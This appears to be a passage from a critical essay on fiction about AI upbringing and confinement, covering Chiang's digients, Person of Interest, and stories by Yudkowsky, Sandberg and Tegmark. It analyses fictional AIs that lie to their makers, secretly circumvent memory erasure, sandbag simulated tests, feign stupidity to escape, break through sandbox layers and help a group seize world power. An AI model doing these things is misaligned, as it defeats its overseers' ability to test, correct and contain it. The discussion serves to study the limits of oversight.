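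The researchers decide that the genome lacks something. Derek blames the researchers, reasoning that children don't flourish in a bad orphanage however many books they have. The result fits either explanation. A later breed, Sophonce, gives the researchers' view some support. Its designers favour solitary, obsessive personalities and discard most of the results, but a few of these digients will study alone for weeks at high speed. One solves puzzles brilliantly but can hardly talk about anything else. Another makes an excellent assistant but pines for his first owner, and his trainer needs several years to raise a version that will work for anyone.

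So in the story, people can speed up the learning of a skill, but not the growth of a rounded person. Even Blue Gamma runs newborn digients at high speed for a week while they learn to see and move, and slows them down only when they need company.

Language models are harder to reconcile with Ana's view, because they have picked up a good deal of common sense from text without anyone raising them. Chiang could fairly answer that the models still depend on human experience, since people had to live the lives that the text records. But accepting that answer means dropping the claim that each new mind needs twenty years of its own. Still, being good at many tasks doesn't show that a model has the judgement Ana would trust with an important decision.

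### Alone in a copy of the world

Jax ends up confined, though nobody decides to confine him. Data Earth merges with a newer virtual world that can't run his kind of digient, and the twenty or so remaining owners can't afford to have his software rewritten. They set up a private copy of Data Earth, which has stadiums and shopping malls but hardly anyone in it.

Jax used to belong to a group of dancers, most of them human teenagers. They visit less and less, and he can't join the live gatherings where they improvise. He could log into the new world from Ana's computer, but he wants to be there rather than control a puppet. His robot body can't go out in public unless Ana or her boyfriend comes too. He gets bored and breaks the robot's wrist turning cartwheels in the living room. Eventually he tells Ana that he sometimes wishes she would suspend him until the move is ready, although he would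 prefer to stay awake.

Isolation protects Jax from people who copy digients to torture them, and it doesn't make him cruel, but its main effect is to stop him from growing up. Derek realizes that Marco and Polo will never be mature enough to make major decisions for themselves as long as they are so sheltered. Anyone trying to both contain an AI and raise it well would have this problem, because an AI that meets nobody has little chance to learn how to treat people.

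A sex-doll company then offers to pay for the move in exchange for copies of the digients, which it would alter until each one loved its customer. Ana objects to the coercion, since the digients would have no choice about what they enjoyed. Marco replies that he only likes what he likes now because Blue Gamma made him that way. Derek doesn't have a very good answer. He signs the contract for Marco, partly because Marco wants it and partly to save Ana from a job that requires her to take a drug to make her fond of Sophonce digients.

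Marco's argument is clever, but it treats all influence as equal. Blue Gamma gave him a general liking for food and let him find his favourites, while the new company would choose whom he should love and keep adjusting him until he did. Marco himself refuses to change what he finds rewarding, because he "might make mistake that stop self from fixing mistake". Robin feared the same thing, and that risk is a good reason for any mind to want to stay corrigible.

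The robot company turns Ana down because it wants a product, and Jax has learned to think of himself as a person. Wolfe (2010) suggests in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang* that the novella could as easily have been called "The Lifecycle of Software Products". Ana thinks that even a copy of Jax would deserve respect, since it would remember living his life. If she is right, a company that raises a machine to make it trustworthy can't then treat it as an appliance.

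### An AI that thinks it is human

In the recent novel *Once a Man*, developers raise an AI in a virtual world and let it believe it is human. They want it to take charge of a society close to collapse, and hope a human life, with its confusion, friendships and losses, will teach it empathy. The people it meets are characters following the developers' plan. The novelist has asked people who understand AI whether something like this could work, and considers the deception perhaps the riskiest part.

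The plan lets the AI live as one of the people it will affect, which Jax never does. Someone who has been poor may govern the poor better than someone who has read about poverty. But the AI's sympathy may depend partly on believing that it is one of us, and it can hardly run a society without finding out that it isn't. It would then learn that its friends were playing parts and that its makers had arranged its bereavements. This would give it a reason to feel betrayed, which Moriarty, in his module, doesn't have. The developers would also be inflicting grief on purpose, as Daniel Cliff did with hunger.

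### Whether a good upbringing gives a good character

These authors all expect the right experiences to make a machine considerate. But a human upbringing works on human nature. Babies are born ready to become attached to whoever looks after them, to mind their disapproval and to be upset when others cry. Parents rely on these tendencies and don't have to create them. A family can raise a puppy and a python with equal patience, but only the puppy will care whether they are pleased. A machine might be even stranger than the python, and unlike the python, it could learn to act as if it cared.

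Even among people, the link between upbringing and character is weaker than it looks. Kind parents sometimes raise cruel children, and when their children are kind, the parents have passed on their genes as well as their example.

Minsky's answer is that engineers should copy human nature into a machine that lacks it, since his characters find that lessons don't work on Robin until he has instincts. But human nature also includes ambition, jealousy and rage, and Snaresbrook expects that mapping Brian's values would draw out most of these. Leaving them out is risky too, because nobody knows what else they do. Brian's conscience also might not be enough to keep Robin decent, because Brian lives among equals, while Robin thinks ten thousand times as fast as anyone who could object.

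Chiang could reply that a machine's nature doesn't have to be human as long as it responds to care. The digients enjoy attention and play, and something like mirror neurons makes them upset when they see another digient in distress. Derek comes to suspect that treating them as human is a mistake. Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, thought that people almost always cope with what they don't understand by pretending it resembles something familiar, and "child" may be such an analogy. Chiang's reply is reasonable, but it means that the breeding has to come before the upbringing, and Ana could only breed out the resentment she noticed.

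The plan in *Once a Man* is weaker because it relies most heavily on experience. The death of a friend teaches empathy to someone who can already grieve, but an AI that can't grieve will learn only how grieving people behave. The novelist could answer that the developers would have to build in human feelings as well as human memories, which brings the plan back to Minsky's.

The stories can't settle whether character comes from upbringing, but Chiang's world would allow a better test than anyone could run on children. Blue Gamma could start a thousand digients from one genome, raise half of them well, neglect the rest, and compare how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Marco and Polo share a genome but have different personalities, which suggests that upbringing has some effect. Ana would refuse to run the experiment, though, because it would require people to neglect five hundred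 digients deliberately.

It would also leave out power. Marco once begs strangers for money, knowing they will complain to Derek, to show that he should have his own account. Derek can end this teenager's trick by telling him off. If Marco were a superintelligence, Derek might not notice the trick, and a scolding would work only if Marco still cared what Derek thought.

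## Person of Interest, a machine its maker taught and then restricted

*Person of Interest*, a crime drama that ran on CBS for 103 episodes from 2011 to 2016, is by far the longest of these stories. Like Jax, who had Ana, its superintelligence has a patient human teacher, a reclusive programmer named Harold Finch. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Finch and his business partner, Nathan Ingram, build the Machine, a system for the US government that monitors e-mails, phone calls and security cameras to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores, so Finch hires John Reese, who used to work for the CIA, to help him prevent them.

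At first the series revealed little about the Machine. Jonathan Nolan, the show's creator, recalls in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show* that executives would have preferred never to mention where Finch's tips came from. PopMatters noted that the Machine mainly serves to start the plot in the early episodes. Its history comes out later, mostly in flashbacks.

### The versions Finch destroyed

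"Prophets" (2014) shows Finch destroying three early versions of the Machine in late 2001. He gives the October version a problem about survival, and it answers that Bob should leave Alice. The answer bothers Finch, so he looks at the code and finds a section he didn't write. The program tells him that he did, and he shuts it down. The November version locks Ingram out, ignores Finch's commands and tries to escape from its computer until Finch pulls the plug. The December version asks to go out. When Finch refuses, it starts a fire to kill him, and he smashes the computer with a hammer.

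Finch later tells Root, a hacker who reveres the Machine, that he made 43 versions and only one didn't try to trick or kill him. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* quotes him on that version: "I could only bring it to heel by crippling it." If the October version was the first, he went through 42 versions in about eleven weeks, or roughly one every two days.

Finch is selecting a character by deleting the ones he doesn't like, and this works only as well as his tests do. Let *g* be the proportion of versions that really are good, and *d* the probability that a bad one hides it well enough to pass. The probability that a version passes is then *g* + (1 − *g*)*d*, and the probability that a version that has passed is good is

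*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*d*).

Suppose that one version in a hundred is good, and that one bad version in a hundred lies well enough to pass. About one version in fifty would then pass, which is close to Finch's one in 43, but a version that passed would be as likely to be bad as good. Finch can infer from his forty-two failures that passing is rare, but not why the last version passed. The versions he caught were also rather clumsy. The October version lied to him about who wrote some code, which he was sure to know, and a cleverer program would have told him that Bob should stay with Alice.

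Finch did change his approach between attempts. After the fire, he told Ingram that he had to show the Machine how to care, and he kept the version he started the next day, January 1, 2002. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, this version learned to care. Finch's own explanation is that he crippled it. Over the next few years, he both taught it to care and restricted it.

### The chess lesson

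The clearest example of Finch's teaching is in "If-Then-Else" (2015). In two flashbacks to 2003, he sits alone at a chessboard in a New York park, talking to the Machine, which replies by text message. *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy* has a transcript of both scenes. Finch explains that there are 72,084 possible games by the second move and 9 million by the third, and the Machine gives the figure for the fourth, 318 billion. Nobody could predict them all, he says, "even you". He says this makes the first move frightening but also leaves many ways to recover from a mistake. The Machine then moves a pawn one square, one of the worst opening moves in chess.

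By the end of the afternoon the Machine is beating Finch and wants another game, but he declines. He says that chess comes from a brutal age, when everyone believed that some people were worth more than others, and that anyone who looks at the world as a game of chess "deserves to lose". "Real people aren't pieces," he tells it, and it mustn't value some more than others or sacrifice any of them.

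Twelve years later, enemies have trapped Finch, Reese and Root in the stock exchange, and the Machine has seconds to find them a way out. It simulates one plan after another. Finch dies in the first, and Reese and Root die in the second. When time runs out, it chooses a plan that gives them a 2.07% chance of surviving, which rises to 22.48% when their colleague Sameen Shaw arrives with explosives. The elevator they need then stops working. Shaw leaves it to press an override button, and an enemy agent shoots her as the doors close on the others.

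The episode has Shaw decide for herself, so the Machine doesn't have to sacrifice anyone. But the Machine had to compare plans in which different people died, and the chess lesson doesn't help much with that. Valuing everyone equally might be a reason to let one person die to save two. Finch rules this out by saying that people can't be sacrificed, but then the Machine needs another way to choose when every plan it can find will probably kill someone.

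Crooks and Liars' *A Machine's Gotta Have A Code* (2015) argues that the Machine's moral code reveals the code of the people who made it. If so, its makers were inconsistent. Finch told the Machine that nobody is worth more than anybody else, but three years later, in 2006, he coded it to sort the people it flags into "relevant" to national security and "irrelevant", and to delete the irrelevant list every midnight.

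Ingram hated the deletions and secretly built a back door so that he could help the people on the list. Finch found out in 2010 and closed it. Less than two weeks later, Ingram died in an attack that killed many people, and Finch discovered that the Machine had classified Ingram as irrelevant. Finch reopened the back door that night and later hired Reese to help the people on the list.

### Restricting what it can say and do

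Finch also limits what the Machine can tell people. For each case, it gives him only a Social Security number, and he has to find out whether that person will be the victim or the killer. Nine digits carry about 30 bits of information, far too little for the persuasive prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment to argue its way out. But the Machine can still use them to send Reese, with a gun, to anyone in America. It can't tell him what to do when he arrives, but it chooses where he goes, and he can't see the names it left out.

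Finch designed the Machine so that it can't act for itself and has to rely on people. He also made it impossible to change remotely, because he fears that a hacker could take it over. He makes an exception for a cyberattack. If one crashes the Machine badly enough, it restarts, calls a payphone and gives whoever answers full access for 24 hours. Finch meant this as a way to repair it. John Greer, who runs a private intelligence company called Decima, has a virus made to cause such a crash so that his people can answer the phone, but Root and Reese get there first.

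Finch's harshest restriction is on the Machine's memory. The Machine deletes itself every midnight and comes back 1.618 seconds later with only its core code and the relevant numbers. Finch did this because it was becoming a person. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* explains that it had grown attached to him, tried to protect him and arranged for him to meet Grace, the love of his life. In a flashback in "B.S.O.D." (2016), Ingram objects that "memories make us who we are". Finch answers that letting the Machine grow beyond what he coded is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

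Finch, of all people, should know what he takes from the Machine when he erases its memory. His father had Alzheimer's disease, and as a boy Finch wished for a device that would look after his father and help him remember. That wish is part of the reason he built the Machine.

### What the Machine does about midnight

In "Zero Day" (2013), Finch and Root break into an office where people type strings of seemingly meaningless characters. The typists were hired online and don't know what the work is for. The Machine invented their chief executive, Ernest Thornhill. Before midnight each day, it prints out its memories in code, and the typists type them back in the next day.

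Finch interrupted the Machine to stop it from developing an identity, but it set up a company to get around the interruption. Spartacus also found a way around being interrupted in Hogan's novel.

Nobody gets hurt and the typists get paid, but the Machine has invented a false identity to undo a safety measure, and it hasn't told its maker. Finch destroyed the October version for adding to its own code and lying about it, and it's hard to see why that was worse. Perhaps he destroyed that version too quickly, or perhaps he should be more worried about this one. Either way, the version that passed his tests isn't corrigible about its own memory, and its survival drive is strong enough that it set up an office to preserve that memory.

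### Finch and Root

When Root understands what the typists are doing, she says, "You killed it every night." She thinks the Machine is a person, and at times God, and that Finch has crippled it out of fear. Gizmodo's critic largely agrees with her, calling the Machine "basically his child" and listing the erasures among Finch's crimes.

"Killed" may be too strong. The core code survives each midnight, and people who can't form new memories are still people, usually recognizable to their families. But no one would accept giving a person amnesia every night because he might become dangerous, so the harm is serious even if it isn't death. Root isn't an impartial judge, though, and her defense of the rights of persons is inconsistent with her threatening Grace to force Finch to come with her.

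Finch would say that even if she is right about what the Machine is, she could be wrong about what it will do. In "Prophets" he tells her that he put it "in chains, bereft of voice or memory". Now that it has both, he says, "it terrifies me". He says people are born friendly, while AIs "are only born with objectives". He fears that he and his friends are just numbers to the Machine, and that it will dispose of them when that becomes useful. He has met 42 versions that behaved more or less this way. If he made a mistake, there might not be anyone left to make it up to.

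By then the argument over whether to free the Machine was partly out of date. Greer's virus had given Finch a chance to release it in 2013, and it had moved itself out of the government facility that held it. For a while even Finch didn't know where it had gone. It kept sending him numbers and began working with Root on projects of its own.

Nolan suggests why the two of them can't agree. In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, he says the Machine can have a different relationship with each person, and with Finch it "honors the terms of the relationship that Finch wanted". He compares it to the CIA, which in 1959 had one group plotting to kill Fidel Castro and another courting him. This is an attractive way to imagine a mind unlike ours, but it makes the Machine harder to trust. If it is restrained with Finch because he likes restraint, he can't infer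 much from that about how it behaves with anyone else.

The A.V. Club's critic thought that Finch and Root were kindred spirits who had both looked to technology for control and predictability. That seems right, and it may be why the Machine upsets Finch so much, since he built it to predict other people but can't predict what it will do.

### Samaritan

Nolan took the idea of a second machine partly from the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and from the history of the atom bomb, which the Americans were the first but not the only ones to build. Arthur Claypool, who studied with Finch at MIT, created the rival machine, Samaritan. Greer gets hold of it and persuades the government to use it in place of the Machine.

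In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Nolan and his fellow producer Greg Plageman discuss a takeover that most people don't notice. The episode "Prophets" shows one. A pollster named Simon Lee predicts that the governor of New York will win re-election by 52% to 48%, but the governor loses by the same margin because Samaritan has rigged the vote. Samaritan then has the winner killed at her victory party so that her running mate, who is easier to control, can take office. It also tries to kill Lee, because he won't accept that his numbers were wrong. Finch's team saves him but never exposes the fraud, and Samaritan has done the same thing in 57 other places.

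Finch can point to Samaritan as what happens when somebody turns on a powerful mind without restricting it. Root can reply that his restrictions did nothing to stop Samaritan, since they applied only to the Machine. Her better argument is that the essential difference between the two systems is Finch himself.

| | The Machine | Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions | 42, all destroyed | None; it is an untested prototype |
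| Memory | Finch erased it every night | Its creator erased it over and over |
| Contact with people | For years, little more than a number at a time | Open from the start |
| Human partner | Finch, who tells it that people aren't pieces | Greer, who wants it to give the orders |

Memory erasure is the one thing the Machine and Samaritan have in common, and comparing them suggests that it doesn't make a machine kind. Gizmodo reports that Samaritan came to life after its creator had repeatedly wiped its memory. The comparison can't show that Root is right about Finch, however, because the systems differ in three other ways. Samaritan might have turned out better with Finch as its teacher, but it might also have lied to him in its first week, as the October version did, and been destroyed with the hammer.

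### Rebuilding the Machine

In "YHWH" (2015), Samaritan tracks down the Machine and nearly destroys it. Finch and Root save its core code in a briefcase, and the last season begins with their attempt to rebuild it. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), Nolan said one of the questions would be, "Will it be the same Machine when you turn it back on?"

In "SNAFU" (2016), the rebuilt Machine has lost its sense of time and perceives everything it has ever seen as happening today. It sees Finch destroying its 42 predecessors, Root committing her old crimes and Reese killing for the CIA. It concludes that they are all threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch corrects the error by showing it a picture of each person the team has saved and explaining how the team helped them.

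Finch had feared that memory would make the Machine dangerous, and each midnight he let it keep little more than its core code. The rebuild counts against that policy, because the code alone doesn't make the Machine good. It also needs to remember particular people and what happened to them, in the right order. Before the rebuild Finch swore not to erase its memory again, and he now builds it as an open system that keeps its records and that the team can question directly.

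### Ten billion defeats

Finch still doesn't want the Machine to fight. In "ShotSeeker" (2016), he and Root make small copies of the Machine and Samaritan, shut them in a Faraday cage, which blocks signals in and out, and let them battle in simulation. The Machine loses more than ten billion times and never wins.

Finch has been keeping the Machine weak in case it turns out to be bad. If the result is right and the Machine is good, he has only made sure that Samaritan wins. His fear of powerful minds still has a basis, since a stronger Machine would be more dangerous if he had misjudged it. But he has to compare that danger with Samaritan's, and he had been reasoning as if the alternative were a world without such a mind.

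Root writes new defences into the Machine but, out of respect for Finch, makes them depend on his permission. Samaritan's agents kill her in "The Day the World Went Away" (2016). Finch then asks the Machine to help him break the rules he has spent years making for himself. The Machine adopts Root's voice, gets him out of custody and helps him steal a virus that will destroy both it and Samaritan.

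In ".exe", Finch hesitates to release the virus. The Machine shows him a simulation of a world in which he never built it, and tells him that Samaritan would have arisen anyway, with nobody to oppose it. Finch can't check this, and the Machine is hardly neutral about whether it should have existed. But the Machine has little to gain from flattering itself, because it is helping Finch to destroy it. It also could have released the virus on its own but leaves the decision to him, which is the best evidence of restraint in the series.

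A copy of Samaritan survives the virus. In the last episode, "return 0", a copy of the Machine fights it and wins, after ten billion straight defeats in simulations. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine's caged copy may have lost earlier because it lacked Root's defences or, as the Machine itself suggests, because it knew that the fights were simulations and that it had other options if it failed.

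The second reason ought to alarm Finch. Ten billion trials show very precisely how a machine behaves when it knows that nothing is at stake, but running more of them can't show how it behaves when something is, because every trial has the same flaw. It would also mean that the Machine did worse than it could on a test and let its maker draw the wrong conclusion, which Finch would have called a trick in 2001. If the Machine can tell a simulated fight from a real one, it could presumably tell a simulated temptation from a real one too.

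### Whether the Machine is good

The series makes a better case for its machine than most of these stories do because it shows how the Machine behaves once people can no longer stop it. After 2013 the Machine can do more or less what it likes, and it keeps saving strangers. It also lets a frightened man decide whether it survives, and it dies while helping him.

The Machine's own conduct is sometimes questionable. In "return 0", it hires snipers who shoot three corrupt policemen to rescue Reese and his friend Detective Fusco. Most people would accept that as defence of others, but it's difficult to reconcile with the lesson that nobody can be sacrificed. "YHWH" has a more troubling case. The Machine has set up another company, whose workers install and maintain its equipment but are forbidden to look inside. One worker looks and then disappears. If Samaritan had been running the company,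 viewers would have had no doubt that it was responsible for the disappearance.

The limits can't explain why the Machine behaves well, because it went on behaving well without them. They may have been useful while Finch was still finding out what he had made. That would justify a trial period, but it would hardly justify erasing the Machine's memory every night for years.

Teaching is a more convincing explanation, and "SNAFU" comes close to testing it. The same code attacks its friends when its memories are in disorder and protects them once Finch has explained those memories. But Finch was also teaching the October version when it told him that Bob should leave Alice. He taught each version with the same patience, yet one learned to care and others learned to lie, so he probably needed some luck in which version he got, as well as the lessons. In Minsky's and Chiang's stories too, lessons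 work only on a mind that is ready for them. The series leaves open the possibility that Finch kept a very good liar who had no reason to stop pretending, though this seems less likely after so many years and the Machine's own death.

The writers also decided how the story would turn out. TV Obsessive's critic admired how slowly they let the Machine's identity form in the background of the human stories. By the time it speaks for itself, the audience has had years to grow fond of it. Nolan said in 2025 that people talk to him about this series more than almost anything else he has made, but he told Semafor that he "wouldn't credit us with any particular gift for prophecy".

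A week after the fight, the surviving copy of the Machine downloads itself from a satellite and starts watching people again. Reese is dead and Finch is in Italy with Grace. The copy calls Shaw, who turned out to have survived the shooting. Nobody is testing it this time, and it first learns what people are worth from a recording the old Machine left.

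## Stories by researchers about an AI in an isolated virtual machine

For years Finch let the Machine tell him only nine-digit numbers, and he still acted on them. Three researchers who study AI risk have written fiction about this difficulty, with much less interest in character than Nolan had. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote his as a blog post in 2008, Anders Sandberg as a role-playing game adventure in 2010, and Max Tegmark as the opening of a popular science book in 2017. All three wanted to show readers how hard it is to lock up a mind cleverer than yours and still use it. Max Harms later wrote novels on the subject.

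### Humanity as the prisoner

Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations to work on the dangers of superintelligence. In *That Alien Message*, he makes humanity the prisoner, because people who imagine a confined AI usually picture themselves as its jailers.

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. If brighter and dimmer stand for 1 and 0, Earth is receiving one bit per second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. Scientists argue about the grid for ten years. Then a second one starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits rule out one of the two leading theories. The grids are pictures of objects moving in five-dimensional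 space. By the fifth picture, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

In Yudkowsky's story, humanity lives in a computer simulation, and someone outside is showing it a film at one frame per decade. After some millennia, people can make out creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock". The creatures seem to think humanity is a slow learner. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why they made the simulation or what they want from the people in it.

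People realize that their keepers have underestimated them and decide to go on looking stupid. They don't search for faults in the simulation, in case they accidentally shut themselves down. The keepers take another million years, in human time, to explain how to reply. People then learn how the keepers think and persuade them to open a connection to their network, and containment fails. The exchange lasts three days for the keepers and half a billion years for humanity, a ratio of about sixty billion to one. Vinge, who doubted that confinement could work, had imagined a prisoner with a ratio of only a million to one.

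Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein wasted nearly all of the evidence he had. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. So *n* bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, and twenty bits can pick out one of about a million. A single frame in the story has over four million bits. There is a limit to what a captive can work out, but it is too high to reassure a jailer. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

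The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the claim about the apple in detail. One problem is that a great many theories fit the same three frames. By a rough calculation, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a one-metre fall on Earth differ by less than a millionth of a millimetre, which is far too small for a webcam to detect. As Yudkowsky himself says, more bits don't help if none of them bears on the question. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a program simulating general relativity could be very short, perhaps under a kilobyte, so a mind with unlimited computing power would at least have it on a list of possible theories. But many wrong theories are just as short, and a long list isn't much use to a confined AI that may get only one try. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) suggest a more practical test for superintelligence, based on whether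 a system can come up with insights like relativity for itself.

The escape in Yudkowsky's story depends more on knowing how the jailers think than on knowing physics. Pictures of their tentacles give some evidence about that, but creatures with tentacles could have very different minds, so this part of the story seems less convincing than the part about the apple. However, the prisoners eventually get to talk to their jailers, and a language model starts with a huge amount of human writing, so it doesn't have to infer human psychology from pictures.

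Changing places also makes readers hope that the prisoners will escape. Nobody in the story discusses what people might owe the creatures, and Yudkowsky ends it before saying what happens to them. The prisoners have ordinary human feelings but still deceive their keepers for as long as it takes, because the keepers could switch them off, so a kind character might not be enough to make a captive honest. People still use the story as an argument. Frost adapted it for an animated video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script.

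### Layers around an oracle

Anders Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and later wrote academic work on question-answering AIs with its director, Nick Bostrom. He wrote *Think Before Asking* for Eclipse Phase, a tabletop game set after superintelligent AIs called TITANs have ruined Earth. In the adventure, a company called Naos secretly builds an Oracle, an AI that is supposed to answer questions truthfully and do nothing else.

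Naos is losing business to its rivals, and a tame superintelligence would be worth a fortune. Toshiro Driscoll-Toyoda, who leads the project, has a better reason than money to build one. He believes that humanity can't survive the TITANs without a superintelligence on its side. He suspects that his own earlier work helped to create the TITANs, and he knows he may be repeating his mistake.

The laboratory is on Fornjot, a moon of Saturn about six kilometres across. As on Herbert's spaceship, an accident there should hurt only the people nearby. The Oracle runs in a virtual world sealed inside another, which is sealed inside another, and so on. Only a gatekeeper AI connects each world to the next. If the Oracle breaks out of one, it arrives in another simulation, where somebody should notice and freeze everything. Naos builds the worlds on different principles so that what the Oracle learns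 from one won't help it with the next. Naos also has two bombs, one of which is kept secret from the team on the moon.

Toshiro sees two ways for an answer from the Oracle to do harm. It could attack the software that receives it, so a newly generated AI checks and rewords each answer first. Its meaning could also do harm, for example by convincing the reader to let the Oracle out, which rewording doesn't prevent. Naos therefore puts simulated copies of its researchers inside the experiment, lets them deal with the Oracle and watches for strange behaviour. The copies think they are running the project. When something goes wrong, the level above freezes them and starts a new set.

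Suppose the Oracle has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer. If the chances are independent, five layers reduce the risk to one in 100,000. But suppose it also has a one in a hundred chance of discovering something that defeats every layer, such as how their designers think. The total risk is then about 1%, and adding more layers hardly changes it. Naos varied its layers to avoid a shared weakness, but they turn out to have one because the same small team devised all the tests.

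The Oracle notices that the tests look like parts of one bigger question. It breaks through every layer to find out what the question is, reads the researchers' minds, and decides that they want to know whether anyone can make a safe oracle. It answers "No" and waits for the next question. Meanwhile, Naos's supervisors, in orbit around the Moon, are watching a simulation in which the project is going well.

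The Oracle has no survival drive and no wish to be free. It doesn't try to protect itself while it waits for a question, so the players' characters are fairly safe when they find it, unless one of them asks it something. While it is answering, it stops anyone who gets in the way, because it wants the answer to be right. Sandberg suggests that if someone asked it to calculate pi, it would start turning the solar system and then the galaxy into computers. Hogan's scientists expected a machine with an overriding purpose to want to go on existing, but the Oracle cares about that only until it has finished answering.

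The Oracle's full report contains a proof that a safe oracle is mathematically impossible. Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but the Oracle truthfully tells them that they can't. Sandberg made up the theorem, so it isn't evidence about real machines. His plot does support the narrower conclusion that a truthful and obedient machine can be dangerous if its makers haven't ruled out harmful ways of finding answers.

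Naos treats people as equipment. Its hired soldiers took over the bodies of a small religious community on the moon and put their minds in storage. The researchers it sent there are copies with edited memories, and it considers them expendable. One researcher argues that they have a duty to restore the community when the project ends. Most of the others agree, and nobody points out that Naos will probably destroy the base.

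Even after the disaster, the organization that sent the players is divided over whether to use the report. Some of its footnotes could each give researchers decades of work.

### The Omega Team

Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. According to SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide to his book, he is also president of the Future of Life Institute, and in 2017 he helped bring researchers and business leaders together to agree on principles for AI. Each principle needed support from at least 90% of those present. He opens the book with a story that the magazine Nautilus also published as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017).

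The Omegas are a secretive team inside a technology company. Their AI, Prometheus, is at first good mainly at programming other AI systems, but it improves itself so quickly that it starts earning money on its first evening. The team needs the money for its plan to take over the world. Like Daniel Cliff, they excuse what they are doing with the belief that somebody less idealistic will build such a machine if they don't.

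Prometheus has no internet connection, only a local copy of much of the web. It can send messages and documents to one computer, which the Omegas control. The programs it writes are a separate danger because nobody fully understands them. The Omegas therefore run them in a virtual machine named Pandora's Box. For a transcription job, one audio file can go in and one text document can come out. The Omegas erase the virtual machine's memory after each job, so the program can't carry what it learned into the next one. They sell this work online under invented names and earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on computing.

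The box is too restrictive for more profitable work, and the Omegas have to keep deciding what else to risk.

| Work for Prometheus | Do the Omegas allow it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Small online jobs | Yes | The work fits in the box |
| Computer games | No | A game needs full access to the player's computer |
| Other software | No | It might spread, although the market is worth hundreds of billions of dollars |
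| Animated films and series | Yes | They are sure that a film can't help it break out |
| Running robotic factories | No | It would control them directly |
| Research reports for engineers | Yes | People do the building |
| Buying advertisements and hiring staff | No | They don't trust it with these jobs |
| Advice on news coverage, bribes and elections | Yes | They think of it as the perfect oracle |

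The Omegas refuse almost anything that could let a program out, but they allow a great deal that works by changing people's minds. Toshiro would have worried about the films, because a harmless file can still have a harmful meaning. After three months, the team's media company is taking in more than $100 million a day. It adds news channels, which at first only earn viewers' trust and begin to persuade them about two years after Prometheus's launch. It also sells excellent online courses that gradually shift students' politics. Prometheus selects candidates and plans their campaigns. Eventually an alliance of the Omegas' companies takes over most of the work of governments, leaving a single group in control of the planet.

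Prometheus never escapes in the magazine version. Impett, reviewing the book, notes that Tegmark insists it would escape sooner or later, and Tegmark returns to the story in a later chapter. But the version without an escape makes the better argument against relying on isolation. Either Prometheus is loyal and a few people have secretly used it to take power from everyone else, or it is disloyal and they have spent years carrying out its plans. An outsider would see the same films and elections in both cases, and the Omegas might not be able to tell the difference either.

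Tegmark presents the result as at least partly good, since conflicts die down and most voters say their lives are getting better. He ends by asking readers whether something like this could happen, whether they would want it to, and how they would write the ending. He told IEEE Spectrum that decisions made "here on our little planet during our lifetime" may determine the fate of the universe. He wants the public to take part in those decisions, although nobody in his story consults the public.

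The study guide's author wonders whether people should treat such a capable being as a prisoner while it transforms human life. The Omegas don't discuss this. They worry that Prometheus's goals may change as it improves itself, but only because it might then try to escape. They show little interest in whether it objects to being confined, even though much of their success depends on its work.

### Why consulting a mind lets it act

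All three authors suggest that a mind people consult is already acting on the world, because its answers change what they do. Yudkowsky's arithmetic about the bits that reach a captive, which narrow down what sort of world it is in, also applies to the bits it sends back, which narrow down what its keepers will do next. If the Omegas let Prometheus say only yes or no, twenty answers could still choose one plan from about a million.

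It helps that the Omegas' engineers test each new technique before they rely on it. They can easily check whether a battery holds its charge, but they can't tell from a working battery why Prometheus proposed it or what else the plan it belongs to will lead to. Political advice is much harder to check, and the Omegas may find out too late that it served someone else's interests.

A sceptic can reasonably complain that these writers give their captives whatever abilities they need to escape, and that a writer who preferred the jailers could easily make the box hold. Yudkowsky gives his captives half a billion years and slow-witted jailers. Sandberg tells the person running the game to treat the Oracle as "a dangerous god". If the players blow up its computer, the Oracle can turn out to have moved minutes earlier. Prometheus reads all of Wikipedia on its first day, and by Sunday night it has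 made a film that moves some of the team to tears.

The authors could answer that the keepers want the machine for these abilities. Toshiro needs a machine that can defeat the TITANs, and the Omegas need one that can outdo every company on Earth. A machine too weak to threaten its keepers would probably be too weak for either job. Tegmark could add that Prometheus can reshape the world without escaping its box.

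This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to lock up a superintelligence and consult it about everything. It is less convincing about machines in general, because different abilities don't have to develop together. A machine could be brilliant at designing batteries and hopeless at understanding people, and Prometheus starts out with poor social skills. Even the Oracle's report describes "crippled" oracles that are imperfect but very powerful. Keepers who wanted only batteries might be able to stop at a machine like that. Toshiro and the Omegas want much more than batteries, and the Omegas also fear that somebody else will build a superintelligence first.

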